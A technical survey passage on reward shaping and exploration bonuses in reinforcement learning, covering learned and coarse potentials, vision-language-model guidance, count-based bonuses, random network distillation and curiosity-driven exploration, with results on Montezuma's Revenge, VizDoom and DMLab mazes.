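Li and colleagues also compared SLOPE with three exploration bonuses, giving every agent the same demonstrations. In a pick-and-place task, two of the bonuses helped considerably, though agents learned more slowly with them than with SLOPE. In a precise peg-insertion task, agents with any of the three bonuses did worse than agents without one, while SLOPE succeeded about 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that the bonuses drew agents away from the narrow range of movements that the demonstrations had shown to work.

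### A coarser map and a map without walls

A reward can spread faster if the agent also learns values for whole regions. In Grześ and Kudenko (2010), *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, the agent learns an ordinary table of values and, at the same time, a single value for each block of neighbouring states. The block's value is the potential of every state in it.

Suppose the corridor of 20 cells is divided into four blocks of five. The first success gives the last block a value, the second gives one to the block before it, and after four successes every block has a value. From then on, the agent receives a shaping reward each time it crosses into a better block, long before the ordinary table is full.

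Grześ and Kudenko tested this on Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The agent got 1 for reaching the top of the right-hand hill and −1 for the left-hand one. The researchers divided the car's position and speed into finer and finer grids, and compared the total reward after equal amounts of training:

| States in the table | Episodes | Total reward, plain Sarsa | Total reward, with the coarse potential |
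|---|---|---|---|
| 231 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| 1,600 | 20,000 | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| 10,000 | about 47,000 | 1,500 | about 7,200 |

The advantage grew with the size of the table, as expected if the gain comes from having fewer values to fill in. But each episode started at a random position, so the car sometimes started near the goal. If every episode started from the same distant point, the coarse values would stay at zero until the first success, just as the fine ones would.

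The designer doesn't need to know the route, but still decides which states to group together. If a block spans a wall, the states on both sides get the same potential, however long the path around the wall is. Grześ and Kudenko call the design of the coarse version "a mixture of art and engineering".

Their second method guides the agent before its first success. It assumes the agent knows where the goal is and what each move does in open space. The program starts with a map that has no walls, calculates the value of every state on that map, and uses these values as the potential. As the agent discovers walls, the program adds them to the map and recalculates the values.

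In the grid with the U-shaped wall, this potential starts out the same as the straight-line one and leads the agent into the U. At (5, 4), against the back wall, the distance to the goal on the map is 3. It rises to 5 when the agent finds that the cell ahead is blocked, and to 7 when the agent has found all three wall cells at the back. The distance keeps rising as the agent finds more of the wall, until the way out through the opening looks shorter than any untested route and the agent leaves the U.

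The researchers combined this potential with R-max, an algorithm that treats every action as having the best possible outcome until the agent has tried it a set number of times. For R-max to keep its guarantees, the potential must never be lower than the true value, because the agent might otherwise dismiss a good action too early. A map without walls meets this condition, since removing walls can't make a route longer. When moves have random effects, a few unlucky outcomes can still make the potential from the revised map too low. The program therefore restores the optimistic assumption for every rarely tried action if the agent has learned nothing new for 100 episodes.

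In a maze where moves went astray 20% of the time, R-max without shaping learned most slowly. The straight-line distance and the fixed map without walls helped about equally, as expected, since they contain the same information. The map that the agent corrected as it went helped most. *ScanDreamer*'s drone relies on the same assumption about unexplored space.

An agent that doesn't know how its moves change its position can learn distances from experience. *The Laplacian in RL* got the distances that reflected the walls this way. It trained a network on the agent's movements to give similar descriptions to states only a few moves apart, so two cells on opposite sides of a wall got very different ones. This requires no map, but the agent must already have moved through the area between itself and the goal.

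The potential can also come from related tasks. Adamczyk and colleagues cite Zou and others (2021), who learn a potential across a family of tasks, with V\* as the ideal. Learning from earlier tasks avoids circularity on the new one, but someone has to choose a family whose earlier solutions are relevant to it, much as the simulators need training buildings that resemble the test buildings.

### Keeping the guarantee while the potential changes

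The original proof of policy invariance assumes a fixed potential. If the agent receives 3 for arriving in a state and the potential rises to 5 before the agent leaves, it loses 5 on leaving, and the two amounts no longer cancel.

Bahrpeyma, whose 2026 survey covers rewards that change during training, gives the standard remedy. For a move at time t, the shaping reward is

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s).

Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential can change during learning without changing the optimal policies, as long as the agent loses the same potential value on leaving a state that it gained on arriving there.

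Many agents, including DQN, store past moves and learn from them repeatedly. By the time the agent reuses a move, the potential that applied when it was made may be long out of date. The program can recompute the stored rewards with the latest potential or take the potential from a copy of the network that changes slowly. Li and colleagues use a slowly changing copy and prove that updates converge for any positive η while the copy stays frozen. A frozen copy gives an ordinary fixed potential, and the proof doesn't cover what happens as the copy keeps changing. Bahrpeyma also suggests a slowly changing copy, but only as an untested safeguard. In practice, Adamczyk and colleagues got much better results when they took the potential from the current network instead.

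It is easy to make mistakes with learned potentials. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed turning any advice into a potential by learning a value function for it, and claimed that shaping with this potential left the optimal policy unchanged. According to Bahrpeyma, Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the method can change the optimal policy, and that correcting it removes much of the gain in speed.

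Another approach is to measure whether the shaping is helping and adjust it. Bahrpeyma describes a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues in which a "teacher" program changes the weights of several extra rewards as the agent improves. It did better than hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in driving a real vehicle off-road, though the extra rewards still came from a designer. Bahrpeyma classified 21 methods that add a changing reward to the task reward, and none both chose the reward by its measured effect and guaranteed that the optimal policy stays the same. The two aims are compatible, and Bahrpeyma suggests requiring that whatever the program learns be a potential, then letting any source of information supply its values.

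### Guidance from language models

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, follow this pattern. The designer writes a short description of the goal. The agent explores without guidance for a while and collects images. The program then gives pairs of these images to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and prompts it to pick the one closer to the goal.

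From the answers, a small network learns a score r for each image, such that the probability of preferring image i to image j is

exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)).

The program maps the score to a range from 0 to 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, and uses the result as the potential, which is set to 0 at terminal states. As the agent collects new images, the program requests more comparisons, retrains the network and recomputes the stored rewards.

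Because the answers affect only the potential, a wrong one can slow learning but shouldn't change which policy is best. Müller and Kudenko could therefore use a small, cheap model, and the agents learned faster on simulated robot-arm tasks even though its answers were less accurate. (Bahrpeyma lists the guarantee as claimed but not independently checked.)

The model relies on its training data, which is enough to identify which of two pictures shows a drawer further open. It is much less clear that this data would help in an unfamiliar maze, where a picture taken against the back wall of the U may look closer to the goal than one taken on the detour.

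Müller and Kudenko describe a 2025 comparison by Klissarov and colleagues, which found that language models are unreliable at predicting how an environment will respond to actions. Judging a route requires such predictions. Learning a reward from the models' preferences worked best of the approaches tested, but the rewards were noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour. Rewards that the models wrote as code matched the task fairly well, but only if the environment came with a useful symbolic description.

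Some systems let the language model revise its code. In Eureka, which Bahrpeyma also covers, the model writes several reward programs, agents train with them, and the model uses the results to write better ones. These programs replace the task reward, so policy invariance doesn't apply. Eureka also has the problem of the first reward. If programs are scored only by whether an agent reached the goal, and none did, all the candidates score the same.

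In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether language models can recognise progress. They used two text-based environments, one with household tasks and one with science tasks. Seven models, without extra training, compared two situations from the same task and picked the one where the agent had achieved more. They were right 92.5% of the time on average, versus 50% for guessing. When they had to place a situation on a list of milestones, the average was 74.7%, versus less than 20% for guessing.

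The researchers then gave each milestone a number from 0 to 1 and used it as the potential for training language-model agents. In every configuration they tested, these agents succeeded more often than agents trained on the final outcome alone.

The method deliberately gives up exact cancellation by discounting later rewards by γρ instead of γ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The agent gains a state's potential weighted by γ when it arrives, but loses only γρ times that potential when it leaves. For ρ below 1, it keeps part of the potential of every state it passes through, so the order and timing of its progress affect the total reward, and the usual proof of policy invariance no longer applies.

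The models compared two situations using only their general knowledge. Zhao and colleagues needed a solution to each task to build the potential, because they drew up the task's milestones from its description and one successful attempt by an expert.

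## Montezuma's Revenge: bonuses for rarely visited states

An exploration bonus doesn't need a map or an expert's solution. For several years, researchers tested these bonuses mainly on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari 2600 game in which the agent has to find its way through a pyramid of rooms full of traps.

### A level that a designer would have to solve first

The first level has 24 rooms, and the agent completes it by reaching one in the bottom row. To leave the first room, the agent must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and then go back to open one of two doors (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*). Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, report that reaching the key takes about 70 decisions, and a mistake can easily kill the agent.

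Many different sequences of those decisions lead to the key, so a random agent needs far fewer than the 10²¹ or so attempts it would need if each decision had one right answer out of two. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. But later rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

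Shaping the whole level would be difficult. It has four keys and six doors, and any key opens any door but works only once. The last room lies behind two doors, so an agent that opens the first doors it finds will run out of keys before reaching it. Opening those first doors also brings an immediate reward, which a good potential would have to offset by giving a higher value to states where the agent has saved its keys than to states where it has used them.

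The designer would therefore have to compare situations as well as places. The keys the agent has picked up and the doors it has opened alone give 386 possible combinations, and the best route from a room can differ between them. To rank these situations correctly, the designer would have to solve the level. Some researchers supplied parts of the solution, as demonstrations by human players or as bonuses based on the game's internal memory. Lintunen and Machado object that giving an agent its subgoals provides what it was supposed to discover.

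### A bonus that shrinks with every visit

Devidze and colleagues combined a learned reward with a count-based bonus. In the simplest form of this bonus, the agent receives, on each visit to state s,

β / √N(s)

in addition to the task reward. N(s) is the number of visits so far, including the current one, and β sets the size of the bonus.

The square root comes from statistics. If an agent estimates an average from N independent samples, its typical error is proportional to 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Adding β/√N to the estimate gives a value near the top of the range consistent with the agent's experience. Koenig and Simmons's optimistic table also made untried actions look good, but the optimism from this bonus shrinks as the agent gathers evidence.

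In 2008, Strehl and Littman added this bonus to the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max { R̂(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] + β / √N(s, a) }

Here R̂ is the average reward so far, E averages over the next states seen so far, and N(s, a) counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s. The value V(s′) includes the bonuses for later moves, so the agent can head toward a rarely tried action from many moves away. Strehl and Littman also proved a limit on how much reward the agent loses while learning.

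Suppose an agent starts each episode at the left-hand end of a corridor and has never gone beyond cell 4. With β = 1, the bonuses are:

| Cell | Visits so far | Bonus for the next visit | Bonus after 99 more trips to cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With γ = 0.9, walking to cell 5 is worth

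0.10 + 0.9 × 0.17 + 0.81 × 0.33 + 0.73 × 0.50 + 0.66 × 1.00 ≈ 1.54.

If the agent has visited the starting cell 120 times, using the same five moves to go back and forth between it and cell 1 is worth only 0.39. An agent without a map can't know about the bonus in cell 5 until it gets there. But the walk to cell 4 alone is worth 0.88, while four moves back and forth are worth 0.33, so the agent still heads for the edge of the region it knows.

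After 99 more trips, no cell in this stretch stands out. If the corridor continues, cell 6 now offers a bonus of 1 and the edge has moved one cell further out. (This relies on the map staying the same from one episode to the next.)

The bonus fades slowly, however. The first 99 visits to cell 5 earn about 18.5 in total. If reaching the goal earns only 1, the designer has to set β well below 1, or the agent may spend a long time exploring instead of finishing the task.

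A rare observation may also be useless. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a small example in which observations can vary without providing evidence about the world, but the agent can also take an informative action, inspection. With a bonus of this kind and a horizon of 64 or more, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection.

### Which functions of the count work

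A designer could also choose a bonus of β/N, which fades faster. In 2009, Kolter and Ng showed that no algorithm with a bonus this small can guarantee near-optimal behaviour after a reasonable amount of experience. After 100 visits, the bonus has fallen to a hundredth of its value after one visit, while the typical error in the agent's estimates has fallen only to a tenth, so the agent may stop exploring too soon.

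Nedergaard and Morales Araya narrow the choice in a different way in *An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025; AISTATS 2026). They argue that the intrinsic reward should depend on the agent's information about its surroundings, not on how the designer represents that information. They prove that the reward must then be a strictly concave function of 1/p(s), where the occupancy p(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s. If the function rises with rarity, each equal increase in 1/p(s) adds less reward than the one before.

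A reward of exactly 1/p(s) fails this condition. It would be useless because each state would contribute p(s) × 1/p(s) = 1 to the average reward, however often the agent went there. Every policy that visits all the states would therefore earn the same average reward.

Within the functions that remain, Nedergaard and Morales Araya single out a family with one parameter, α:

I(s) = 4/(1 − α²) × [ (1/p(s))^((α+1)/2) − 1 ]

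With α = 0, the formula is 4(1/√p(s) − 1). If the agent has made T visits in total, p(s) is N(s)/T, so 1/√p(s) equals √T/√N(s), and the formula is the count-based bonus apart from constants. As α approaches −1, the formula becomes log(1/p(s)). Maximising its average spreads the agent's visits as evenly as possible, which is maximum entropy exploration, a method researchers had derived separately. With α = 0, a state that takes up 1% of the agent's time earns 2.25 times as much as one that takes up 4%, but only 1.43 times as much with α = −1.

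A reward based on occupancy doesn't fade by itself, because an agent that keeps spending 1% of its time in a state keeps earning the same reward there. To reproduce β/√N(s), the designer has to reduce the weight of the reward in proportion to 1/√T.

This family is special because, as the weight of the intrinsic reward grows, the best occupancy moves from one that favours the task reward to a uniform one along the equivalent of a straight line in the space of probability distributions. The proof assumes that the agent can divide its time among the states in any proportions, but in Montezuma's Revenge the agent can't reach the bottom row without first passing through other rooms. The theory also leaves open which α is best and how to estimate p(s) from images, and its worked examples have only two or three states.

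### Counting screens that almost never repeat

An agent that sees only the screen can't rely on counts of its visits to each state, because nearly every count stays at 0 or 1. Bellemare and colleagues therefore derived a pseudo-count from a density model, a program that learns from past images how probable a given image is.

Let ρ be the probability that the model assigns to an image, and ρ′ the probability it assigns after training on that image once more. If the model were simply counting, the image would have appeared N̂ times among n̂ images, and one more appearance would raise both numbers by 1:

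ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations for N̂ gives

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

For example, if ρ = 0.02 and ρ′ = 0.0297, the pseudo-count is 2. If ρ′ is only 0.0201, the pseudo-count is 196. The initial probability ρ is the same in both cases, but in the second, training the model on the image once more barely raises it, as would happen if the model had already been trained on many similar images.

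The researchers checked this on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. Their model shrank each screen to 42 × 42 grey pixels and predicted each pixel from its neighbours. The pseudo-count for the far side was almost zero when the chicken first reached it, and grew with further crossings even though the cars were in different places each time. It stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position, which the chicken had visited about 140,000 times, compared with 1,285 visits to the far side. The pseudo-counts were much smaller than the true counts but in the right order.

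In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent used a version of DQN and received a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the screen's pseudo-count. The bonus is 0.5 for a new screen, about 0.05 for a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 for a pseudo-count of 100. After 50 million frames, the agent had visited 15 rooms, while the same agent without the bonus had visited two. With the bonus, the average score was 2,461 at that point and 3,439 after 100 million frames, which was a record at the time. One run consistently scored 6,600.

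Optimistic starting values helped in only one of the five hard games that Bellemare and colleagues tried, Freeway.

The results also depended on the learning algorithm, a version of DQN that the researchers had modified to learn partly from the complete return of an episode. Without this change, the agent still explored much more than one with no bonus, but its performance soon deteriorated. They also compared bonuses across 60 games with another algorithm, A3C. By 200 million frames, a bonus of 1/√N̂ did better than none, while 1/N̂ did poorly, perhaps because it shrank too quickly.

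*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the simple pixel model with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images much better. The theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time. Otherwise, each repeat of a familiar image would change its probability by a similar amount, and the pseudo-count would not grow.

### Predicting a random network

Burda and colleagues avoided counting altogether. Their method, random network distillation (RND), uses two neural networks that take the screen as input and produce a list of numbers. The first, f, has random weights that never change. The second, f̂, learns to reproduce the output of the first on the screens that the agent sees. The bonus is the squared error,

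‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖².

The outputs of f are arbitrary and serve only as targets for f̂ to learn. f̂ makes small errors on screens like those it has trained on and larger errors on unfamiliar ones. The researchers first tested this on images of handwritten digits. They trained f̂ mostly on zeros, with a few examples of another digit, and its error on that digit fell as they added more examples of it. Because f always gives the same output for the same screen, the method also largely avoids the "noisy television" problem, in which random events keep an agent's prediction errors high.

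The agent learned with PPO, using separate estimates of future game rewards and future bonuses. The bonus estimate included bonuses from later games, because a place the agent has not yet seen will still be new in the next game. The estimate of game rewards covered only the current game, since otherwise the agent could have collected an early reward, lost on purpose and started again to repeat it.

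With the bonus as its only reward, the agent consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. In four of five runs the best score was 6,700. The agent scored points as a by-product of exploring, because keys open doors that lead to new screens. But its scores weren't consistently high, because it had no incentive to repeat familiar actions.

An agent that received both kinds of reward often found 22 of the 24 rooms. After about 2 billion frames, its average score was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. In a related experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms and completed the level once, scoring 17,500. These results were also records at the time, but they took about 20 times as much play as the 2016 score of 3,439, which was reached in 100 million frames.

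To complete the level, the agent has to save its keys by leaving two easy doors shut, giving up an immediate reward for each. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost rewards, so the agent discovered this strategy only rarely and by accident. They conclude that RND can handle local choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not decisions that the agent has to coordinate over a long time. Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could get reliably, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments were still rare in its experience.

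### Other games

It was unclear how much of this progress came from the bonuses. Each new method also brought a different learning algorithm or more training, and researchers usually tuned the bonus on Montezuma's Revenge itself. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested several bonuses with the same agent, Rainbow, an improved form of DQN. The researchers tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and trained for 200 million frames, with five runs per game.

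They compared the bonuses with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent usually takes the action it values most but occasionally picks one at random. They also tested noisy networks, which add random noise to the agent's network and pay no bonus. The table gives average scores on the seven games that Bellemare and colleagues had classed as hard to explore with sparse rewards:

| Game | ε-greedy | Pseudo-counts (pixel model) | Pseudo-counts (PixelCNN) | RND | Noisy networks |
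|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 5,199 | 2,435 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 19,422 | 4,340 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,246 | 1,338 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,555 | 1,646 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,684 | 3,025 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| Pitfall! | −5 | −7 | −11 | −2 | −16 |

The bonuses raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge about sixfold but did not clearly improve the score on any of the other six games. RND was hardly better than the older pseudo-counts. Across 60 Atari games, the bonuses helped in a few and did about as much harm in others. Pseudo-counts with the pixel model raised the score on Seaquest from 16,045 to 27,028, while RND lowered the score on Chopper Command from 12,578 to 2,675. Only noisy networks were better than ε-greedy overall.

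Tuning the bonuses on five other games didn't change this result, and neither did training for 1 billion frames. In the longer training, only RND continued to improve on Montezuma's Revenge. But Ali Taïga and colleagues had tuned the bonuses for the shorter training, and they acknowledge that tuning for 1 billion frames would probably have given better results. They also left out the separate value estimates that Burda and colleagues had used with RND, so they tested only the bonus, not the complete method.

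The results also depend on the learning algorithm. With PPO, RND had raised the score on Venture from 0 to 1,859 and on Private Eye from 105 to 8,666, but Rainbow did well on both games without a bonus. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that this may be because Rainbow stores past moves and replays the important ones more often, so it can learn from a rare success without a bonus that sends it back to the same place. A bonus may therefore add little when a better learning algorithm can learn from a few chance successes.

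### The game in 2026

Bonuses for new screens no longer give the best results on Montezuma's Revenge. Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, learns "options", skills that it can follow for many steps after a single decision. It first learns features of the screen that change slowly as it plays and relate to what it can control. For each feature u, it trains one skill with the reward u(s′) − u(s) for a move from state s to state s′, and another with the negative of that reward. This looks like a shaping reward without discounting, but the agent learns the potential from its own experience and uses it only to train the skills. A separate network learns from the game's rewards when to use the skills.

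In the first room, the agent could reach the key with a handful of these skills. Some of the skills it learned there also let it use ropes and avoid skulls in rooms it had never seen. After 200 million frames, Wayfarer did better on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye than Rainbow and two other strong agents, but it did not exceed the human reference score on either game. Like the other agents, it never scored above zero on Pitfall!.

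Search methods do even better if the program can return the game to any earlier position. Go-Explore, which works this way, had already reached 400,000 points in 2019. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) keeps the RND error but doesn't train a policy to maximise it. The paper argues that such training is inefficient because the bonus keeps changing as the agent explores, so the policy has to keep adjusting.

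Their program instead runs many copies of the game in parallel and plays random actions in each for a few steps. It then picks the surviving copy with the highest score, breaking ties, which are common when rewards are sparse, by choosing the one with the largest RND error. Copies in which the player has died restart from the chosen copy's position. When the search has found a good route, a second program trains a policy on it, starting near the end of the route and gradually moving the starting point back.

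The search needed about a tenth as much gameplay as standard methods that use intrinsic rewards. The trained policies set new records on Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Pitfall! among methods that use no game-specific knowledge. Restoring an earlier position is easy in a simulator but often impractical for a physical robot.

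## First-person mazes: curiosity as prediction error

In a first-person maze, the agent sees only what is in front of it, whereas the screen in Montezuma's Revenge shows the whole room. The same corner of the maze looks different from every angle, so a new image often shows a familiar place. Curiosity rewards are based on prediction rather than on how rare an image is. The agent learns to predict what it will see after each action, and its reward depends on how wrong the prediction was or how much its predictions have improved.

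### Rewarding errors or rewarding improvement

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both kinds of reward at the start of the 1990s. In the first version, a "world model" predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and the agent receives a reward whenever the model is wrong. The reward shrinks as the model learns and makes smaller errors, so the agent looks for things the model can't yet predict.

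Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, explains the flaw in rewarding prediction error. If part of the environment is random, the model keeps making errors there, and the agent keeps collecting rewards without learning anything. The 1991 remedy was to reward improvement in the model's predictions. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, adds that the first version relied on the optimistic assumption that a large error would lead to an improvement.

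Let e be the model's error on a move, and e′ its error on the same move after learning from it. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write the first reward as e and the simplest form of the second as e − e′.

Suppose one button always shows a 1, and another shows 0 or 1 at random. The model stores a prediction for each button, starting at 0, and after each press moves it a tenth of the way towards the number that appeared. For the first button, the prediction error is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and after 20 presses about 0.12. For the random button, the error always averages 0.5, whatever the model predicts. An agent that gets the prediction error as its reward will end up pressing the random button.

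In this example, rewarding e − e′ doesn't help. Every update removes a tenth of the error, so pressing the random button still earns the agent 0.05 on average. Schmidhuber's 1991 system avoided this with a second network, which learned how large the model's error usually was in each situation. The agent's reward was the fall in that estimate. For the random button, the estimate settles at 0.5 and then rises as often as it falls, so the reward averages zero.

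Schmidhuber tested the system in a world of 100 states that responded to the agent partly at random. The model's error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The test measured how well the agent learned about its world, and the agent had no goal to reach.

### The intrinsic curiosity module

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, went back to rewarding prediction errors because they knew of no practical way to compute learning progress. They tried to keep unpredictable but irrelevant things out of the prediction. Their example is a tree in the wind. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so an agent that predicts pixels would stay curious about the leaves forever.

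Their intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) has two parts that learn together:

- The inverse model turns the images before and after a move, s and s′, into lists of 288 numbers, the features φ(s) and φ(s′). From these, it predicts which action the agent took.
- The forward model takes φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′). Its prediction is φ̂(s′).

The reward for the move is

(η/2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

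where η sets its size. The agent learns from the sum of this and the task reward. Leaves don't help the inverse model to work out whether the agent turned left or walked forward, so training gives the features no reason to record them.

The features should also cover things that the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as another vehicle. The inverse model's task doesn't guarantee this. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that the features may leave out important things the agent can't immediately influence.

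### Finding a vest in nine rooms

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in VizDoom, a research platform built on the video game Doom. The map had nine rooms joined by corridors, and the agent had to find a vest that was always in the same place. It received a reward of 1 for finding the vest and 0 otherwise. Episodes lasted at most 2,100 steps. The three settings used the same task reward and differed only in where the agent started.

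In the "dense" setting, the agent started at one of 17 places, some of them close to the vest. The learning algorithm, A3C, could find the vest by chance, but learned much faster with ICM. In the "sparse" setting, the agent always started 270 steps from the vest by the best route. A3C failed alone but learned the task quickly with ICM. A version that predicted pixels instead of features also learned quickly, perhaps because every episode began with the same wall textures, which made the images easier to predict.

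In the "very sparse" setting, the start was 350 steps from the goal. A3C and pixel-based curiosity never succeeded, while ICM achieved a perfect score in two of its three runs (reported as 66%). *Flow-based Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (2019) repeated these tests using the original code. Pixel-based curiosity again worked in the sparse setting and failed in the very sparse one, and random network distillation failed in both.

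Two further tests checked where the benefit came from. In the first, random numbers replaced the curiosity reward, and no agent reached the vest, so an arbitrary extra reward wasn't enough. In the second, white noise covered 40% of the image in the sparse setting. ICM still achieved a perfect score, while the pixel version did much worse.

With no task reward, the curious agent learned to follow corridors and often crossed the whole map. To test whether this was more than memory of one map, Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on curiosity alone in one map, then moved it to another with different textures and trained it to reach the vest in the very sparse setting. It learned faster and scored higher than an agent starting from scratch. This test was easier than the one DD-PPO passed because the agent could train in the new map, whereas the DD-PPO agent had to reach goals in unfamiliar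 buildings without further training.

Curiosity can also run out too early. The researchers trained another agent to play Super Mario Bros. on curiosity alone, then moved it from the first level to the third, where it couldn't get past a certain point. Further training there reduced the average distance it covered from 319 to 98. Everything before the obstacle had become predictable, so the agent received almost no reward and its policy gradually deteriorated.

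### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues, who included Pathak, trained agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, with curiosity as the only reward. Agents using features from an inverse model outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers suggest this works because game designers place rewards where a curious player will find them. Buildings aren't laid out to reward curiosity, so success in games is weak evidence that curiosity will lead a robot to a particular room.

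Another experiment used a first-person maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room furthest from the goal. With only the task reward, the agent never found the goal. With curiosity added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

A follow-up experiment added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. This is the "noisy television" problem, which had until then been mostly a thought experiment. Even a perfect model can't predict the next channel, so every switch earns a reward, however long the agent has been watching. If a switch earns 0.01 on average and γ = 0.99, switching forever is worth 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, as much as reaching a goal with a reward of 1 on the next move.

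Learning slowed drastically with features from either an inverse model or a fixed random network. With longer training, though, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently.

ICM had ignored white noise over 40% of the image, but the same kind of features failed with the television. This is probably because the noise was there whatever the agent did, whereas the agent's own action changed the channel. To recognise the action "switch channel", the inverse model has to detect the change in the picture, so the features have to include information about the picture. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) draws the same distinction between noise already present in the environment and noise that an action triggers.

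Randomness isn't the only cause of prediction errors that never go away. Burda and colleagues point out that errors also persist when the model is too simple or the agent can't see everything relevant. The second condition holds in first-person mazes, where most of the maze is always out of view.

Researchers have since found practical ways to reward improvement, which Pathak and colleagues lacked in 2017. In Hou and colleagues' method, a second network predicts the average error that the model's previous version would have made. The reward is that prediction minus the current model's error, both on a logarithmic scale. Channel switching earns nothing on average once both versions predict the next picture equally well. In a 3D maze with a source of noise, agents with this reward explored more states than agents with earlier curiosity rewards.

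Bhaskara and Wang instead train a network to estimate the error that will remain after the model has learned all it can, and subtract this from the current error. In a grid world with both learnable and random parts, their agent learned faster and built a more accurate model than agents rewarded for raw errors or rare states. Error-based rewards are still in use. The robot in *Learning to See through Action* (2026) gets a curiosity reward based on the errors of its vision model and world model.

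A reward for improvement keeps the agent away from things it can't learn, but the agent can still spend a long time on learnable things that are far from the goal.

### Rewarding places that take effort to reach

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) bases the bonus on distance instead of prediction error. The agent gets a bonus only for observations that take many steps to reach from the ones in its memory. Switching the channel on a TV earns no bonus, because the new picture is only one step away from what the agent saw before.

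A neural network learns to estimate the distance from pairs of images that the agent saw as it moved around. Pairs at most k steps apart are examples of "near", and pairs much further apart are examples of "far". Leaving out the pairs in between makes the two groups easier to separate. The network gives any two images a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the agent could get from one to the other within k steps.

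At the start of each episode the memory is empty. At every step, the program compares the current image with each one in memory and takes the 90th percentile of the scores as the overall score C. The maximum would be the obvious choice, but a single mistaken match could then cancel the bonus. The bonus is

α(β − C)

where α sets its size. With β = 0.5, a familiar place gives a penalty. This worked well when all episodes had the same length, but if the agent can end an episode early, Savinov and colleagues prefer β = 1, which never gives a penalty. The program stores the image only if the bonus is above a threshold. If it stored every image, the current one would always be a step away from the last, and the agent would never earn a bonus.

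Like the best shaping rewards, this one is meant to measure walking distance, but from places the agent has already been. The agent can learn this distance without anyone knowing where the goal is.

In the VizDoom maze, agents with this bonus reached a 100% success rate at least twice as fast as agents with ICM. A harder test used DMLab, a 3D simulator that generates a new maze for each episode. The agent got 10 points each time it reached the goal, then restarted at a random place in the same maze. Each episode lasted the equivalent of two minutes. The researchers trained the agent on hundreds of mazes and tested it on hundreds of others. In the "very sparse" version, the agent never started in the same room as the goal.

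The table shows averages over 30 runs. The last column shows how much of the maze the agent covered when trained with no task reward.

| Method | Sparse | Very sparse | Sparse, with doors | Area covered without a task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 27.0 | 8.6 | 1.5 | 191 |
| ICM | 23.8 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 72 |
| Episodic curiosity, distance network trained first | 26.2 | 24.7 | 8.5 | 475 |
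| Episodic curiosity, distance network trained throughout | 41.6 | 40.5 | 19.8 | 472 |
| Grid Oracle | 56.7 | 54.3 | 29.4 | 796 |

Training the distance network throughout helped greatly, probably because the agent's early random movements cover little of a maze. But the Grid Oracle, which uses the agent's coordinates to reward it for each new region, did better in all these tests. Knowing exactly where the agent has been therefore helps a lot, even without information about the goal.

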